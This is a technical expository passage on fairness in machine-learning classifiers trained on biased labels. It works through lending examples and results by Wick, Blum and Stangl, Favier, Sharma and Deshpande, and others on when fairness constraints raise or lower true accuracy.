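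The empirical case rests partly on evidence of faulty measurement. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that the police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime. This is a reason to doubt a recorded gap, but it does not prove that the true gap is zero, since faulty measurement can exaggerate a real difference. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) distinguishes people's innate potential from the abilities they have developed. Groups with equal potential may have developed unequal abilities, and a lender needs to predict repayment now.

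Yeom and Tschantz proved that if the equality assumption is false, enforcing demographic parity limits accuracy, averaged over the two groups, to at most one minus half the true difference in base rates. In the second account, where the base rates are 0.50 and 0.25, even a lender with perfect information could not exceed 0.875. Enforcing parity would also harm some borrowers, since 55% of the steady workers newly approved in group B would default.

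The moral case is based on responsibility. Hertweck and colleagues discuss an example in which women have worse repayment records than men. Lenders may have allowed men more delays, which makes the records misleading, or more women may be single parents, which makes repayment harder. Women are not responsible for either cause, so one can argue that neither should count against them.

But not every difference between groups is unjust. Hertweck and colleagues note that if a genetic disease is more common in one population, spending more on that population's check-ups could be fair. They conclude that knowing whether the underlying differences are just is not enough to decide whether to enforce demographic parity. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) likewise argues that the real disagreement is about these assumptions about the world, not about whether to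 be fair to individuals or to groups.

People may assume by default that groups are equal. In the user study *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), participants preferred models with equal accuracy across groups when they had no information about group performance or when group performance was equal. This is evidence of what people expect, but it doesn't show whether any particular groups are alike.

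Yeom and Tschantz also propose a middle position, in which a fraction α of the recorded gap is real. The recorded base rates in the example differ by 0.25, so a lender who sets α at 0.4 would accept a gap in approval rates of up to 0.10. The lender cannot determine α from the records and would have to justify the choice with an audit or other outside evidence.

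## Accuracy measured against biased and corrected labels

Biased labels distort a classifier's testing as well as its training, because developers usually take the test data from the same records. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, argue that this can make a trade-off between fairness and accuracy appear where none exists. They object that researchers build fair classifiers because they distrust the labels, and then use the same labels to measure the classifiers' accuracy.

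### The argument step by step

Wick and colleagues assume that "we're all equal", meaning that true labels do not depend on the group. A perfect classifier would then approve both groups at the same rate. A classifier that approves them at different rates must be making mistakes about at least one group, so correcting those mistakes would both improve accuracy and reduce the disparity.

If the labels are biased, however, a classifier that has learned to repeat their errors scores well on the test, while one that avoids those errors has correct predictions counted as mistakes. A fairer model can therefore have lower measured accuracy even when more of its predictions are correct.

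Wick and colleagues assume that the true labels are fair, which makes it possible for fairness to improve a classifier's accuracy but does not guarantee it. In response to the concern that this assumption makes their argument circular, they point out that tossing a coin for every applicant is also fair but not accurate. Experiments have to show whether fairness improves accuracy.

The two scores are highest for different decisions about a type of applicant exactly when that type's recorded and true shares of positives lie on opposite sides of one half. This happens for the steady workers in the lender's group B if half of the group's positives are mislabelled.

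Ordinary carelessness does not have this effect. If a clerk reverses every label with the same probability e, and e is below one half, then

measured accuracy = (1 − 2e) · true accuracy + e

This shrinks the differences between classifiers but leaves their order unchanged. The argument therefore needs lopsided errors, not just poor records.

### Simulating the missing truth

Real data sets rarely come with true labels, so Wick and colleagues generated artificial data. Each artificial person had features, a group, a true label and a recorded label, and only the recorded label depended on the group. They also used COMPAS, where they treated recorded reoffending as the truth and then added biased labels. Because reoffending rates differ between the groups, they made a second version of the test data by removing some people until the rates were equal.

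According to the poster by Wick and colleagues, the setting for label bias ranged from 0 to 1 in the fully artificial data and from 0 to 0.5 in COMPAS. They compared six systems:

- logistic regression trained on the biased labels
- logistic regression trained on the true labels, an ideal that is out of reach in practice
- random guessing in proportion to the biased labels
- logistic regression with a fairness penalty computed on the training data
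- logistic regression after reweighing, an older method that gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and label
- logistic regression with the same fairness penalty, but computed on separate, unlabelled data

The penalty is the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities of a positive label. Computing it requires no labels, so a developer can include people with no recorded outcomes. Wick and colleagues measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' approval rates. They measured accuracy with a weighted F1 score, which combines the share of each class that a classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

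The fairer classifiers sometimes scored lower than ordinary logistic regression on the biased labels, as in earlier research. They scored higher on the true labels, and their lead grew with the amount of label bias. In one COMPAS experiment, with label bias at 0.25, the researchers varied only how strongly two classifiers enforced fairness. Stronger enforcement lowered the scores on biased labels and raised them on true ones. This reversal was clear but small, with all scores between roughly 0.58 and 0.65.

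A second experiment added selection bias. The researchers held label bias at 20% and, in eight steps, lowered the probability that a positive training example belonged to the protected group. The test data and the unlabelled data had no selection bias. Ordinary logistic regression became unfair to the protected group, while reweighing and the penalty on training data overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. All three methods lost accuracy on both sets of labels. The penalty on unlabelled data kept the two groups' approval rates nearly equal throughout and produced a more accurate classifier than ordinary logistic regression, even on the biased labels.

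### The reviewers' objections

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), one reviewer objected that all the experiments used synthetic data. The reviewer also called it a critical limitation that the method assumes the unlabelled data is fair, and was unsure how anyone would collect such data. A bank's list of everyone who applied for a loan may come closer to fair data than its list of past borrowers, but it still leaves out people who expected a refusal and never applied.

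Another reviewer suspected the paper of attacking a straw man. In this reviewer's experience, researchers either assume the labels are correct, in which case a perfect classifier is also fair, or assume they are biased and know that the trade-off concerns accuracy on those biased labels. The reviewer added that earlier work had already tested fair classifiers on simulated label bias. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer admitted to perhaps underestimating the confusion about label bias and revised the score. The published version acknowledges that the earlier work used the same strategy.

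According to the meta-review, NeurIPS accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers considered its experiments weak. The objection about synthetic data still applies to the COMPAS results in the published version, because Wick and colleagues chose both the true labels and the label errors. Their simulations show that a misleading trade-off can arise from plausible assumptions, but not how often it does.

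### Wrong labels and missing people

The simulations also did not explain why some methods coped with label bias but overcompensated for selection bias. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023) explain this mathematically. They imagine a fair world whose data are biased before anyone sees them, and ask which methods recover the fair world.

Suppose group B has 200 people, half of whom have steady jobs. Of those with steady jobs, 90% would repay, compared with 10% of the others. Group A is identical, and its records are complete and correct. The table compares two ways of damaging group B's records.

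| Group B | True population | Half the positives mislabelled | Half the positives missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a steady job | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| People without one | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Share positive, steady job | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Share positive, no steady job | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Approval rate if the lender approves steady workers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Mislabelling removes nobody from the data, so any given rule approves the same share of group B as before. The right rule, which is to approve the steady workers, still shows no disparity, and a method that looks for rules without disparity can find it. But it can also pick the wrong rule, because approving only people without steady jobs shows no disparity either.

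Missing positives change the mix of people in the records. The right rule now approves 50% of group A but only 37% of group B, so a method that requires equal approval rates cannot use it. The way to equalize the rates with the least loss of accuracy on these records is to also approve 20 of group B's 95 applicants without steady jobs. Applied to the whole population, this policy would approve about 61% of group B and lower accuracy in that group from 0.90 to 0.82.

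Favier and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. Suppose the groups have equal base rates, but selection removes positives more often than negatives in only one of them. The true probabilities then show a disparity on the selected data, however many records there are. The one exception is a group whose features reveal nothing about the label. Minimizing the measured disparity therefore leads away from the fair distribution. Wick and colleagues' penalty on unlabelled data avoided this error because selection had not altered those data.

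The two kinds of damage also call for different arithmetic. Losing half the positives halves the odds of a positive label, meaning the ratio of positives to negatives, for every type of applicant in group B. Among steady workers the odds fall from 9 to 4.5. Reweighing gives each example from group a with label y the weight

w(a, y) = P(a) · P(y) / P(a, y)

with all the probabilities taken from the data. This makes group and label independent in the weighted data, and it multiplies all the odds within a group by the same number, just as selection did. In the last column of the table, reweighing produces a positive share of 0.87 for steady workers and 0.08 for the rest, in both groups. These differ a little from 0.90 and 0.10, because the data as a whole still contain too few positives. Favier and colleagues note that reweighing exactly reverses selection bias only if the overall share of positives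 has not changed.

Mislabelling half the positives halves the share of positive labels, and multiplying the odds by a single number cannot restore the true shares. After reweighing, the share is 0.84 for group A's steady workers and 0.60 for group B's, but the true share is 0.90 in both groups. The lender would still make the right decisions here, since both numbers exceed one half. If 80% of group B's positives had the wrong label, the reweighted share would be 0.46 and the lender would turn away group B's steady workers.

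A lender that knew how often records were mislabelled or missing could correct either problem with a separate cut-off for group B. The cut-off would be 0.25 for the mislabelled records and 0.33 for the incomplete ones, because a true share of one half appears as those values. The lender would need to know which problem the records had to choose the right cut-off.

Sometimes the records can rule out an explanation. In one of Favier and colleagues' examples, no man with only a bachelor's degree has a positive label and every man with a doctorate has one. If errors depend only on group and true label, none of the men's labels can be wrong, so their true base rate must be the recorded 71%. By the same reasoning, the women's true rate must be between 27% and 41%. Label bias in a world with equal base rates therefore cannot have produced these records. The test assumes that the recorded shares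 are known exactly, and real data seldom contain subgroups whose labels are all positive or all negative.

Experiments support reweighing less strongly than the theory does. Favier and colleagues interpret Wick and colleagues' curves as showing that reweighing corrects selection bias but not label bias. However, Wick and colleagues reported that it overcompensated for selection bias. The 20% label bias in that experiment may explain part of the discrepancy. In Favier and colleagues' own simulations, which used random forests, reweighing did not fully correct even selection bias. They suspect that random forests respond weakly to weights, but have no firm explanation. Legast, Fouss and Calders later added both kinds of bias to real data sets with little discrimination, and found that other characteristics of the data also affect how well a correction works.

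### School results predicted and observed

A few real data sets have two sets of labels, so researchers can repeat Wick and colleagues' comparison without simulating the errors. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) uses one called SchoolPerformance, which has 856 student records. Its creators asked people to predict how the students would do at school. These predictions serve as the biased labels, and the students' actual results serve as the less biased ones.

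Defrance and colleagues trained neural networks on the human predictions, using a range of fairness methods at different strengths, and averaged the results over five random divisions of the data. Fairer networks were less accurate when scored on further human predictions, but more accurate when scored on the actual results.

The ranking of the methods changed too. Those that combined fairness and accuracy better on the human predictions did worse on the actual results. One plausible reason is that a method can score well on the predictions by preserving more of what the predictors believed, including their mistakes. A developer who chose a method by the usual test would have tended to choose a poor one.

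The actual results were not produced by correcting the predictions, and Defrance and colleagues expect them to still contain some bias. If schools had marked one group more harshly, for example, the results would contain that bias. They are still a sensible standard for judging the predictions, because they are what the predictors were trying to guess. The more serious limitation is that this is a single, small data set. It is also an unusually clean case, since few lenders or employers can later observe the outcome for everyone they assessed.

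### A shrinking gap on shrunken outlines

The measured disparity can be as misleading as the measured accuracy. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) demonstrates this with models that mark which pixels of a photograph belong to a face. The researchers used 30,000 face images from CelebAMask-HQ and shrank the recorded outlines for some of the women but none of the men. They scored each model by the overlap between its outline and the reference outline, as a percentage of the total area the two cover. The disparity is the men's average score minus the women's.

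| Training data and method | Gap measured on recorded outlines | Gap measured on true outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the women's outlines shrunk | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| Three quarters shrunk | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Half shrunk, with the researchers' correction | 12.0 | 0.5 |

Between the first two rows, the true gap tripled, but an auditor with only the recorded outlines would have seen fairness improve slightly. Nobody had applied a fairness method. The model was trained on more shrunken outlines and learned to draw women's faces too small, which brought its outlines closer to the faulty records.

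The third row shows the opposite mistake, where the usual test against the recorded outlines makes a successful correction appear to reduce both accuracy and fairness. The correction lets the model learn a separate drawing style for each group, then has it draw everyone in the style learned from the men. The average overlap with the true outlines rose from 93.1% to 96.7%, and the gap between the groups nearly vanished. Against the recorded outlines, the average overlap fell from 89.3% to 89.0% and the gap widened slightly.

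Standard fairness penalties did not achieve this. With half the outlines shrunk, the true gap was still 5.6 points under a demographic parity penalty and 5.7 under an equalized odds penalty. Fairness methods therefore do not automatically recover accuracy lost to label bias, even when the bias is severe and affects only one group. The correction worked because the researchers knew which group had sound outlines. In most real data sets nobody knows this for certain, and if every group's outlines are faulty, the method can reproduce the faults.

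### Trade-offs that are not artefacts

A fall in accuracy on recorded labels does not show whether fairness reduces true accuracy. When the lender approves group B's steady workers, measured accuracy falls by the same amount whether the records are wrong and true accuracy has risen, or the records are correct and true accuracy has fallen.

In Wick and colleagues' simulations with the version of COMPAS where the groups' reoffending rates differed, enforcing equal rates at first lowered accuracy even on the labels they treated as true. It raised accuracy only once they had injected enough label bias to outweigh the difference between the groups. They stress that earlier findings of a trade-off are sound under the assumptions those studies made, and leave practitioners to judge which assumptions fit a given data set.

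Defrance and colleagues also tested their methods on large US census surveys, whose labels they consider free of label bias, though not of other biases. One task was to predict who has public health insurance. They grouped people separately by sex, age and race, and limited how far each group's rate of positive predictions could differ from the overall rate. The best accuracy was 78.9% when the limit was half the overall rate, and 77.5% when it was a tenth. Label bias probably does not explain that loss, since the survey asks people directly about their insurance and does not rely on anyone's judgement of what they deserve.

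## When a fairness constraint undoes bias in the training data

Fairness penalties raised true accuracy in Wick and colleagues' simulations but did nothing to repair the models trained on shrunken face outlines. Blum and Stangl proved that, under certain assumptions, a lender can train on biased records, require equal opportunity as measured on those same records, and still get the Bayes-optimal classifier for the target distribution. The lender does not need to know how many people the records omit or mislabel.

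### What the theorem assumes

Call applicants strong if the Bayes-optimal classifier would approve them and weak if it would reject them. The features that make an applicant strong may differ between groups. If they did not, the lender could learn the rule from group A alone and ignore group B's records. The theorem assumes that:

- the same share p of each group is strong
- in both groups, a share 1 − η of strong applicants and a share η of weak ones would repay, where η is below one half and the same for every type of applicant
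- group A's records are sound
- the corruption of group B's records depends only on whether a person would repay, not on any other feature
- the lender has unlimited data and a hypothesis class that contains the optimal classifier

Together, the first two assumptions give the groups equal base rates. The corruption follows the earlier model, with the same ν, except that people in group B who would default can now go missing too. Those who would repay stay in the data with probability β₊, and those who would default stay with probability β₋.

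### One case in numbers

Suppose there are 800 applicants, a quarter of them in group B. Half of each group is strong, and η is 0.2. Only a fifth of group B's positives stay in the data, which is otherwise unbiased.

| | True positives in the population | True negatives in the population | Positives in the records | Negatives in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong | 240 | 60 | 240 | 60 |
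| Group A, weak | 60 | 240 | 60 | 240 |
| Group B, strong | 80 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Group B, weak | 20 | 80 | 4 | 80 |

Among group B's strong applicants, the records now contain more defaulters than repayers. A model trained without a fairness constraint therefore rejects everyone in group B. Equal opportunity prevents this, because a lender that rejected all of group B would also have to reject every good borrower in group A.

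| Classifier | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on the target distribution | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve strong applicants in A, reject all of B | 80.6% | 72.5% | 0.80 |
| Approve strong applicants in both groups | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| Reject everyone | 55.6% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Approve everyone | 44.4% | 50.0% | 0 |

Unconstrained training results in the first row, and training with an equal opportunity constraint results in the second. A developer who tested both on the records would conclude that the constraint had lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, when it had raised it by 7.5.

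The gain depends on the assumption that the groups are alike. If the 720 remaining records accurately represented the population, the 0.6 points would be a real loss.

### Two inequalities and their proof

Writing r for group B's share of the population, the theorem requires

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition holds when the strong applicants across both groups have more positive labels than negative ones, and the second when the weak applicants across both groups have more negative labels than positive ones. In the example, the strong applicants have 256 positive labels and 80 negative ones, and the weak applicants have 64 and 320, so both conditions hold. Unconstrained training follows the majority within each group, so it predicts a negative label for group B's strong applicants, who have 16 positive labels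 and 20 negative ones. The constraint ties the two groups' predictions together, so training follows the majority across both groups, where group A's sound records outweigh group B's damaged ones.

The proof first shows that the optimal classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. Its true positive rate in group B is the share of labelled positives who are strong. Corruption multiplies the numbers of strong and weak positives by the same factor, β₊(1 − ν), so this share does not change. It is 80 out of 100 in the population and 16 out of 20 in the records.

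A competing classifier could keep the same true positive rate by making mistakes that offset each other. In group B, it could reject a tenth of the strong applicants, losing 1.6 labelled positives on average, and approve two fifths of the weak ones to gain 1.6 back. But this swap adds 30 errors on the records, because most of the newly approved people are labelled as defaulters. Blum and Stangl show that undoing such a swap always reduces the error. The only competitors left to consider therefore reject the same fraction of strong applicants in both groups, or approve the same fraction of weak ones.

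As that fraction grows, the number of errors changes at a constant rate. The best classifier is therefore at one end of the range, so it is either the optimal classifier or one that rejects or approves everyone. In the example, rejecting everyone adds 256 − 80 = 176 errors and approving everyone adds 320 − 64 = 256, so the optimal classifier makes the fewest errors. The two inequalities are the general form of these comparisons.

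If the first inequality fails, the constraint can lower true accuracy. Suppose that the two groups are equally large and η is 0.4, with everything else as before. The strong applicants in the records then have 144 positive labels and 160 negative ones, and the constrained lender rejects everyone in both groups. Its true accuracy is 50%, compared with 55% for the unconstrained lender, which judges group A properly.

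This is less of a risk when group B is small and outcomes are predictable. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both inequalities hold for any β₊ and β₋ above zero and any ν below one. Group B must keep some correctly labelled positives, because otherwise it has no true positive rate to compare.

### Which remedy suits which corruption

Other remedies work for some kinds of corruption but not others. In the table, "works" means that the method recovers the optimal classifier. For constraints, it means that they do so when inequalities like the two above hold.

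| Remedy | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works | Works | Works |
| Equalized odds | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Reweighting group B to match group A | Works | Works | Can fail |

Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong, because wrong labels distort false positive rates, as they did for the lender's steady workers. Even a perfect classifier can violate it. If group B has 50 positives and 50 negatives, and 20 of the positives are wrongly labeled negative, a perfect classifier appears to make 20 false positives among 70 recorded negatives, a rate of 0.29, compared with zero in group A. Positives missing from the data don't cause this problem, because a false positive rate is computed only among negatives.

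Demographic parity fails when positives are missing because, as Favier and colleagues explained, the right rule no longer approves equal shares of the two groups in the records. In the 800-person example, it approves 50% of group A's recorded applicants but only 30% of group B's. To equalize the rates with the fewest recorded errors, the lender would also approve 24 of group B's 84 recorded weak applicants. True accuracy would be 77.9%, higher than without a constraint but below the optimal 80%.

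Mislabelling removes nobody from the records, so approval rates stay correct and demographic parity can still recover the optimal classifier. Sharma and Deshpande derived conditions for this, which reduce to the same two inequalities as for equal opportunity when label errors are the only problem. Blum and Stangl were therefore too pessimistic in dismissing demographic parity for this kind of corruption too. Sharma and Deshpande also state their result for missing people, but it is wrong there because the proof treats approval rates in the records as equal to those in the population. Blum and Stangl's counterexample has no noise, but half of group B's positives are missing. The perfect classifier approves a third of group B in the records and half of group A, so demographic parity rules it out even though Sharma and Deshpande's conditions hold.

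The lender can reweight the data instead of using a constraint. It gives group B's positive examples extra weight until the group's weighted base rate equals group A's, and then trains as usual. If only a fifth of group B's positives remain in the data, each counts five times, which restores the original proportions exactly. If the bias comes from wrong labels, reweighting doesn't restore the proportions exactly, but Blum and Stangl proved that the resulting decisions are still correct.

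Matching group B's share of positives to group A's differs from the standard reweighing formula, which moves both groups towards the overall share. When 80% of group B's positives are mislabelled, the standard formula gives the group's steady workers a positive share of 0.46, and the lender turns them away. Matching group B to group A gives them 0.66, and the lender approves them. The overall share is too low because it includes group B's wrong labels, whereas group A's share is assumed to be sound.

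Defects in the data can combine in a way that leaves the base rate unchanged, so methods that look only at base rates miss them. In an example adapted from Blum and Stangl, group B has 30 positives and 90 negatives, and a perfect classifier exists. Only 18 of the negatives enter the data, and 18 of the positives have the wrong label. The data then contain 12 positive labels among 48 people, which matches the true base rate of 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. But the people who should be approved have 12 positive labels and 18 negative ones, so training without a fairness constraint rejects them all. An equal opportunity constraint still recovers the perfect classifier here, as long as group B makes up less than about 83% of the population.

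### Corruption that keeps people in order

Blum and Stangl's proof depends on strong applicants all being equally predictable. Sharma and Deshpande found a more general argument by following what corruption does to each person's probability of a positive label. If an applicant in group B has a true probability s, the share of positive labels in the records of similar people is

(1 − ν)s / [s + c(1 − s)], where c = β₋/β₊

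In the 800-person example c is 5, so a repayment probability of 0.8 becomes 0.44 and 0.2 becomes 0.05. These probabilities are wrong, but they still rank the people in group B correctly by how likely they are to repay. Other common models of corruption also preserve this ranking, including those where labels are wrong in both directions, unless the errors are so frequent that they reverse the labels' meaning.

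Because the order survives, the corruption acts like a shift in the cut-off for group B. Approving people with a recorded share of at least one half amounts to requiring a true probability of at least 0.83, which even the strong applicants don't reach. An equal opportunity constraint also shifts cut-offs. On the scale of true probabilities, they become

group A: 1 / [2 − λ/((1 − r)q)]

group B: 1 / [1 + (1 − 2ν)/c + λ/(β₋rq)]

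where q is the true base rate and λ is the strength of the correction. If λ is 0.05, group B's cut-off falls from 0.83 to 0.63 and group A's rises from 0.50 to 0.54. Neither equals one half in group B's case or stays there in group A's, but this does no harm. Everyone's true probability is either 0.2 or 0.8, so any cut-off between those values gives the optimal decisions.

With this argument, Sharma and Deshpande proved that Blum and Stangl's two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient for recovery when noise is uniform. They also guarantee recovery when some people are more predictable than others, if η is replaced by an upper limit on the noise across all types of people. The groups must still have equal base rates.

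Real populations contain people whose chance of repaying is close to one half, and for them a misplaced cut-off does change the decision. Sharma and Deshpande set these people aside by considering an ideal classifier that abstains whenever the true probability is too close to one half. If it satisfies equal opportunity among the people it judges, then under the same inequalities, an equal opportunity classifier trained on the biased data agrees with it about all of them, though this guarantee doesn't cover the people set aside.

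Another theorem covers any population and any hypothesis class, including classes that are too simple to contain the Bayes-optimal classifier. It requires the most accurate classifier in the class to satisfy equal opportunity on the target distribution, and to remain the most accurate when all the probabilities shift slightly. The number ε measures the largest shift for which this must hold. In return for this generality, β₊ can differ from β₋ by no more than a factor of 1 ± ε. The 800-person example would need an ε of at least 0.8, which is a large shift. Sharma and Deshpande's claim that the result covers extreme under-representation is therefore true only if people who would repay and people who would default are missing at nearly the same rate. The theorem allows more mislabelling. If ε is 0.05, group B is a fifth of the population and nobody is missing, up to a quarter of the group's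 positives may have the wrong label.

### How much data recovery takes

All these theorems assume unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues tested Blum and Stangl's result on finite samples, using the software from *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*. They generated artificial people with three features, put a fifth of them in group B and set η to 0.4. They then deleted some of group B's positives from the training data and trained a logistic regression under equalized odds, which the theory also allows when positives are missing. The table shows how often the trained model agreed with the optimal classifier about new people, averaged over 50 runs and all levels of deletion.

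| Training examples | Agreement with the optimal classifier | Comparison with unconstrained training |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 84% | Unconstrained training was often closer when few positives were missing |
| 3,000 | 94% | Unconstrained training was closer when at most 20% were missing |
| 30,000 | 98% | The constraint was closer at almost every level of deletion |

With 300 examples and 90% of group B's positives removed, agreement for group B was only about 64%. The model had seven parameters, so larger models would probably need even more data. However, η was close to its limit of one half, and even the optimal classifier was wrong about 40% of people. Recovery should be easier when outcomes are more predictable.

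Akpinar and colleagues then violated the assumptions one at a time, using 30,000 training examples. The worst results came from unequal base rates. When the optimal classifier would approve 80% of group A and 50% of group B, and 40% of group B's positives were missing, the constrained model made the same decision as the optimal classifier for only about 42% of group B, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. In this case, the optimal classifier's true positive rates are 0.86 for group A and 0.60 for group B, so it violates equalized odds and the constraint excludes it.

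Deleting members of group B regardless of label did less damage. Agreement for group B stayed above 90% for small deletions and fell to 69% when 99% of the group was deleted, which left about 60 people to learn from. Blanking out one feature for some of group B left agreement above 95% at most levels, but agreement fell to about 64% when the feature was missing for the whole group.

Agreement also fell when labels were noisier in one group than in the other, which was predictable because equalized odds cannot handle such errors. Akpinar and colleagues did not test equal opportunity, the constraint Blum and Stangl recommend for mislabelled positives, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well their main result holds with limited data.

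### Reweighting towards the true labels

Jiang and Nachum try to recover the probabilities of the true labels instead of constraining the classifier. They assume that the recorded labels stay as close as possible to fair ones. For demographic parity, this implies that the true odds of a positive label equal the recorded odds multiplied by a constant for each group.

The constants are unknown, so the method finds them by trial:

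1. Train a classifier on the records, with every example counting equally.
2. Compare each group's approval rate with the overall rate.
3. If a group's rate is too low, give more weight to its positive examples and less to its negative ones.
4. Retrain with the new weights and repeat.

Jiang and Nachum proved that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of applicant count slightly more than others. This difference doesn't matter if the classifier is flexible enough to fit every kind well. They also see a legal advantage in not changing the labels, because a court might regard changed labels as falsified data.

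Like reweighing, this correction can exactly reverse the loss of positives, but it can't exactly reverse mislabelling at a constant rate. It therefore suits the paper's own definition of label bias better than Blum and Stangl's.

In one test, Jiang and Nachum used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so they could score the results on true labels. They relabelled a randomly chosen fifth of the training images as "2", then required the classifier to answer "2" for 10% of images, the true rate. Accuracy was 88.2% without correction and 96.2% with their method, compared with 97.9% for a classifier trained on the true labels. A standard method that builds the constraint into the training objective reached 94.1%. The test conditions were favourable, because the researchers knew which label was over-used and how common it should be.

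On five real data sets, they had only the recorded labels to score against. They tried four fairness measures on each, and their method made more errors than unconstrained training in all 20 cases. Either biased labels or overcorrection could explain this, and the size of the increase gives some indication of which. On Adult, enforcing demographic parity raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5%. On Communities and Crime, where the task is to predict which US communities have high crime rates, it rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. The corrected classifier could match the true labels as well as the ordinary one matches the recorded labels only if at least 18% of the recorded labels were wrong. Someone who finds that implausible should conclude that the communities' true crime rates differ partly with their racial make-up, and that the method has overcorrected.

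### Recovery with more information

Recent methods rely less on the assumption that groups are alike and more on other knowledge about the data. With *ProbLog4Fairness*, the developer describes how the labels might have gone wrong and trains the classifier with that description built in. One experiment used the CelebA label "mouth slightly open", which annotators had applied inconsistently. Training on cleaned labels improved the F1 score by about 10%. The method achieved part of this improvement using the original labels and the assumption that errors depended on whether the person was smiling, had high cheekbones or appeared in a blurry picture. It also brought the differences between these groups closer to those in the cleaned data, which need not be zero.

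An unlabelled sample of the whole population can also replace the assumption of equal base rates when positives are missing. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study populations whose base rates change after training, but missing positives have the same mathematical effect. In a group with base rate π,

approval rate = π · true positive rate + (1 − π) · false positive rate

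Suppose the lender has a list of everyone in group B who applied, without outcomes. A rule that approves the strong applicants approves 50% of the people on the list. Its true and false positive rates, 0.8 and 0.2, can be read off the biased records, because missing positives don't distort them. The formula for approval rates then gives

0.5 = 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π)

so the true base rate π is 0.5, although the records show one in six. The lender can now reweight the records without assuming anything about group A. The calculation needs a rule that is better than guessing within group B, and it fails if positives are mislabelled, since that changes the measured false positive rate.

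A fairness constraint can also appear to recover accuracy because it is compared with a poor baseline. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) considers data in which all labels are correct but the groups appear in the wrong proportions. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a hospital's training data and 30% of the patients it will treat. Ordinary training gives the minority too little weight. A fairness constraint may happen to correct this and raise accuracy, but increasing the minority's weight directly would do at least as well. The best weight is 30% with unlimited data, but it falls between 10% and 30% when the data include few minority patients, because giving them a weight of 30% would make the model erratic.

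Asiaee and Aryan therefore recommend comparing fair classifiers with a baseline that already has the best weights. Any accuracy still lost is then due to the constraint itself, apart from estimation error. They report that, in experiments on artificial data and the Adult and COMPAS datasets, this comparison removed the misleading gains.

The gain in the 800-person example is of a different kind. Group B's strong applicants have 16 positive labels and 20 negative ones. Giving the group more weight would multiply both counts by the same number, so a lender with a separate rule for each group would still reject all of these applicants.

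## The tension that remains after data and model are repaired

In the 800-person example, an equal opportunity constraint raised true accuracy because the lender's records were wrong. Now suppose the records are right, nobody is missing from them, and the lender already uses the most accurate classifier its features allow. A fairness constraint can then only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. Whether it lowers accuracy depends on the fairness measure and on how the groups still differ.

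### Unequal base rates

Suppose that each group has 100 applicants, that 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay, and that the lender knows exactly who they are. If it approves only those 100 people, both groups have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, so the lender satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds without losing any accuracy. But the approval rates are 0.60 for group A and 0.40 for group B, and the lender can equalize them only by rejecting people who would repay or approving people who would not.

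| Approval rate in both groups | Good borrowers rejected in A | Defaulters approved in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 20 | 0.90 |

Demographic parity lowers accuracy by ten percentage points in every row. This is half the difference in base rates, which Yeom and Tschantz proved is the minimum loss. The lender can choose only how to distribute the mistakes, and approving more of group B means lending to people who will default.

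Better prediction does not remove the accuracy loss from parity, and can increase it. Suppose the lender can only sort applicants into a stronger type, of whom 80% repay, and a weaker type, of whom 30% repay. Group A has 60 stronger and 40 weaker applicants, and group B has 20 and 80, so the base rates are the same as before. Approving only the stronger type gives the correct decision for 74% of applicants. Parity loses the least accuracy if the lender also approves 40 of group B's weaker applicants, which lowers accuracy to 66%. Perfect prediction would raise accuracy under parity from 66% to 90%, but the accuracy lost to parity would grow from 8 percentage points to 10. Once prediction is perfect, only a change in the base rates can remove this loss.

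### Equal base rates, unequal predictability

Other measures conflict with accuracy when the base rates are equal but one group is harder to predict. Suppose that half of each group would repay and half of each group has a steady job. In group A, 90% of the steady workers repay and 10% of the others do. In group B, the figures are 70% and 30%. The most accurate classifier approves the steady workers in both groups.

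| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Error rate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Demographic parity requires no loss of accuracy here, while equal error rates, equal opportunity and equalized odds all do. Chen and colleagues showed this for error rates: when noise differs between groups, their error rates can't be equal unless some decisions are not optimal. Demographic parity avoids the loss only because the base rate is one half and the features are symmetrical. If 30% of each group would repay, and the lender could identify them all in group A but knew nothing about anyone in group B, then to be as accurate as possible it would approve 30% of group A and nobody in group B.

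*No-Free-Fairness* proves that when error rates must be equal across groups, the lowest possible overall error is the minimum error for the harder group. Here that is 0.30, compared with 0.20 for the best unconstrained classifier. Unlike the paper's results about learning from samples, this bound applies to each population separately. It does not depend on the learning algorithm or on how much data the lender has.

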